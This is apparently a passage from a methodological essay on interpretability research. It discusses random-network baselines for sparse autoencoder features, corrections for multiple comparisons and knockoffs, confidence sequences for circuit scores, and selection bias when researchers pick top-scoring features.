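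The control suggests why random networks do so well. A network with random weights still treats the same word consistently. If its input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths. An SAE could learn a feature for "lemon" from these activations, and the label "lemon" would correctly predict when it fires. Nonlinear layers complicate this, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mostly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

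Trained and random models did differ in how many tokens their features responded to. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of a feature's total activation on its strongest examples, the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and 3 for a feature that fires equally on eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models and tended to be lower in random ones, whose features mostly detected single tokens. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the features from the noise control had high entropy too. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, only that a high average label score doesn't show that they do.

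### Dictionaries with random parts

One can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Gemma-2-2B whose feature directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In others, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could adjust the threshold at which a feature fires but not the pattern it responds to.

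| Score | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature as a probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The causal editing test transfers selected features from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

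Training clearly improved reconstruction and editing. It also improved labels, since only about 30% of features with a random encoder had label scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. But in probing, an SAE with random directions did as well as the trained one, perhaps because some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance.

The paper nevertheless concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs on all of these scores. This conclusion depends largely on another baseline, whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. It had a label score of 0.88, explained 79% of the variance, and had editing scores as high as 0.78. But the limit leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can satisfy it and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular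 to its starting value. These results show that training doesn't have to move directions far, but they don't show that random directions are good enough.

Randomising the SAE gives a baseline for how much its training contributed. A dictionary could beat that baseline even if its features reflect nothing the model learned, so a second baseline randomises the model instead.

Circuit researchers have had less need for an untrained model as a baseline, because a circuit claim starts from something the model can do, and GPT-2 with random weights can't do the IOI task. Shi and colleagues used random circuits for a narrower test, of whether a circuit's edges matter more than others in the same trained model. The closest equivalent for a feature is to compare the effect of changing it with the effect of an equally large change along a random direction, or to another feature that fires about as often.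 Starting from a task doesn't remove the need for an untrained baseline entirely, though, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

### Searching 16,384 features

Suppose a researcher tests each of 16,384 features for an association with deception. A feature passes if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong when there is no association, is below 0.05. If none of the features is associated with deception, about 819 will still pass. If 200 are, and the test detects 80% of them, those 160 will pass along with about 809 features that have no association.

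The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. A feature would then need a p-value below about 0.000003, and the chance of any false positive on the list would be at most 5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's slightly less strict version for their 24,576 features because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand. Geneticists face the same problem when they test millions of genetic variants, and *scikit-covtest* (2026) gives their usual threshold as $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

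Such strict thresholds also exclude many real associations. Researchers who can tolerate a few errors often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false entries on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate. The first $k$ features pass. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.30 and $q = 0.05$, the first four pass, while a Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

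*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with 20 quantities, five of which had changed. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 26% of the detected changes were false. The Bonferroni correction almost eliminated false detections but found only 61% of the real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 91% of the real changes, with a false discovery rate of about 5%.

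The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Features in a dictionary may violate both conditions, because sparsity often makes one feature fire in place of another. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows any dependence, would make the thresholds for 16,384 features about ten times stricter.

None of these corrections accounts for tests that the researcher doesn't report. Someone who tries four layers, three dictionaries and two scores has run 24 searches, even if only one appears in the paper. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the measures and cut-offs before running the analysis, and reporting every configuration, including those with unfavourable results.

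### Fake copies of features

The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate without calculating p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used it to look for features associated with the sentiment of film reviews. The method generates a fake copy of each feature. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals but contain no further information about whether a review is positive. A classifier then receives both sets, and each feature's score is the weight the classifier gives it minus the weight it gives the copy:

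$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A feature that adds no information of its own is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 features.

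Enkhbayar takes this to mean that at most 10% of the 129 are false and that the other three quarters of the 512 features are noise or spurious, but neither conclusion follows. The 10% limit applies to the average share of false features over many repetitions, so a particular list could contain a larger share. A feature can also miss the threshold because the sample was too small or because another feature carries the same information, as often happens when a dictionary splits a concept. The guarantee also depends on realistic copies, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, although SAE activations are usually zero on most inputs.

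The word "real" in the title is also too strong. The method tests whether a feature helps predict sentiment, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that such a feature may not be causally important. In the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, the feature with almost no effect had ranked first among 39 that passed a Benjamini–Hochberg selection, so interventions are still needed even when the error rate is controlled.

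### Stopping when the score looks good

Errors can also arise with a single candidate if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ calculated after each sample. For a true average score $\theta$ they satisfy

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

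A confidence sequence with $\delta = 0.05$ is valid whenever the researcher stops sampling, so it has to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. After 2,000 samples, the simplest ordinary interval extends 0.03 on either side of the estimate, and the simplest confidence sequence extends 0.07. A more sophisticated sequence, which is narrower when scores vary little, reduced the 0.07 to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments.

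Those experiments were on circuits. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on altered IOI sentences and restored the normal activations of 3 to 13 heads, which recovered 96% to 97% of the model's usual behaviour. With the more sophisticated method, 102 samples were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90%. The original 87%, which is a different score, has no such uncertainty estimate. But 3 heads did nearly as well as 13, so even a precise recovery score gives little evidence that a circuit is complete. Asiaee also warns that the method can't show whether a score measures the right thing.

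### Do circuits need the same corrections?

One could argue that these requirements amount to a new standard for features. Someone who picks a feature from a dictionary of millions needs a false discovery rate and a test for machine-written labels, but Wang and colleagues, who studied their attention heads by hand, needed neither.

However, the extra risk comes from the search, and automated circuit discovery also searches. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers. Testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 475 false connections if none were real. Discovery methods usually rank connections and keep the top few per cent, so they don't report an error rate. Asiaee recommends a correction whenever researchers scan many heads or circuits and pick the best, and Shi and colleagues already corrected their minimality test for the number of edges.

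Researchers can test a whole circuit on new prompts, and it would probably perform badly if most of its edges were false positives. A list of features associated with deception can't be tested this way, because nobody claims that the features do something together. But a few useless edges might not affect a circuit's performance, so a claim about a particular edge still needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

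The standard is therefore better based on the number of candidates than on whether they are features or circuit components. A head picked from 144 candidates needs a correction for multiple tests, but a feature chosen in advance and tested once does not. Names that a language model gives to the components of an automatically discovered circuit need held-out tests as much as feature labels do. The comparison with an untrained network is the test most specific to features, because label scores, unlike circuit scores, don't depend on the model's ability to perform a task.

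### Typical features and the best ones

Heap and colleagues compared averages, which a few excellent features would barely change. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features in a dictionary are variables the model relies on, while the rest respond to single tokens, as they might in an untrained network. The average label score would be almost the same as for an untrained network. It would be wrong to dismiss the 100 because of that score or to cite them as evidence for the other 9,900.

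Testing a random sample of features shows what the typical feature is like. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen features pass a test, the share for the whole dictionary is probably between 60% and 78%. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare good features. In the example above, a random sample of 100 would miss all the important ones about 37% of the time.

Picking the features with the best scores has the opposite problem, because some of those scores are high by luck. Suppose 1,000 labels are each right 80% of the time, and a researcher tests each on 100 texts. The best label will score about 93% by chance, then fall back to around 80% on new texts. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best features on one set of texts and reporting their scores on another.

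Researchers should also run the same search in an SAE trained on an untrained model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary of 34 million features, so it should be compared with the best features in an equally large dictionary for an untrained model. If those features fire only on single words, while the bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, then the average label scores of the two dictionaries don't matter much to the claim about the bridge feature.

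Random samples would be useful for circuits too. Most of what researchers know about circuits comes from a few they chose because the task was simple and the results were clear. Marks and colleagues generated thousands of circuits automatically, and testing a random sample of 100 would show how well a typical circuit does.
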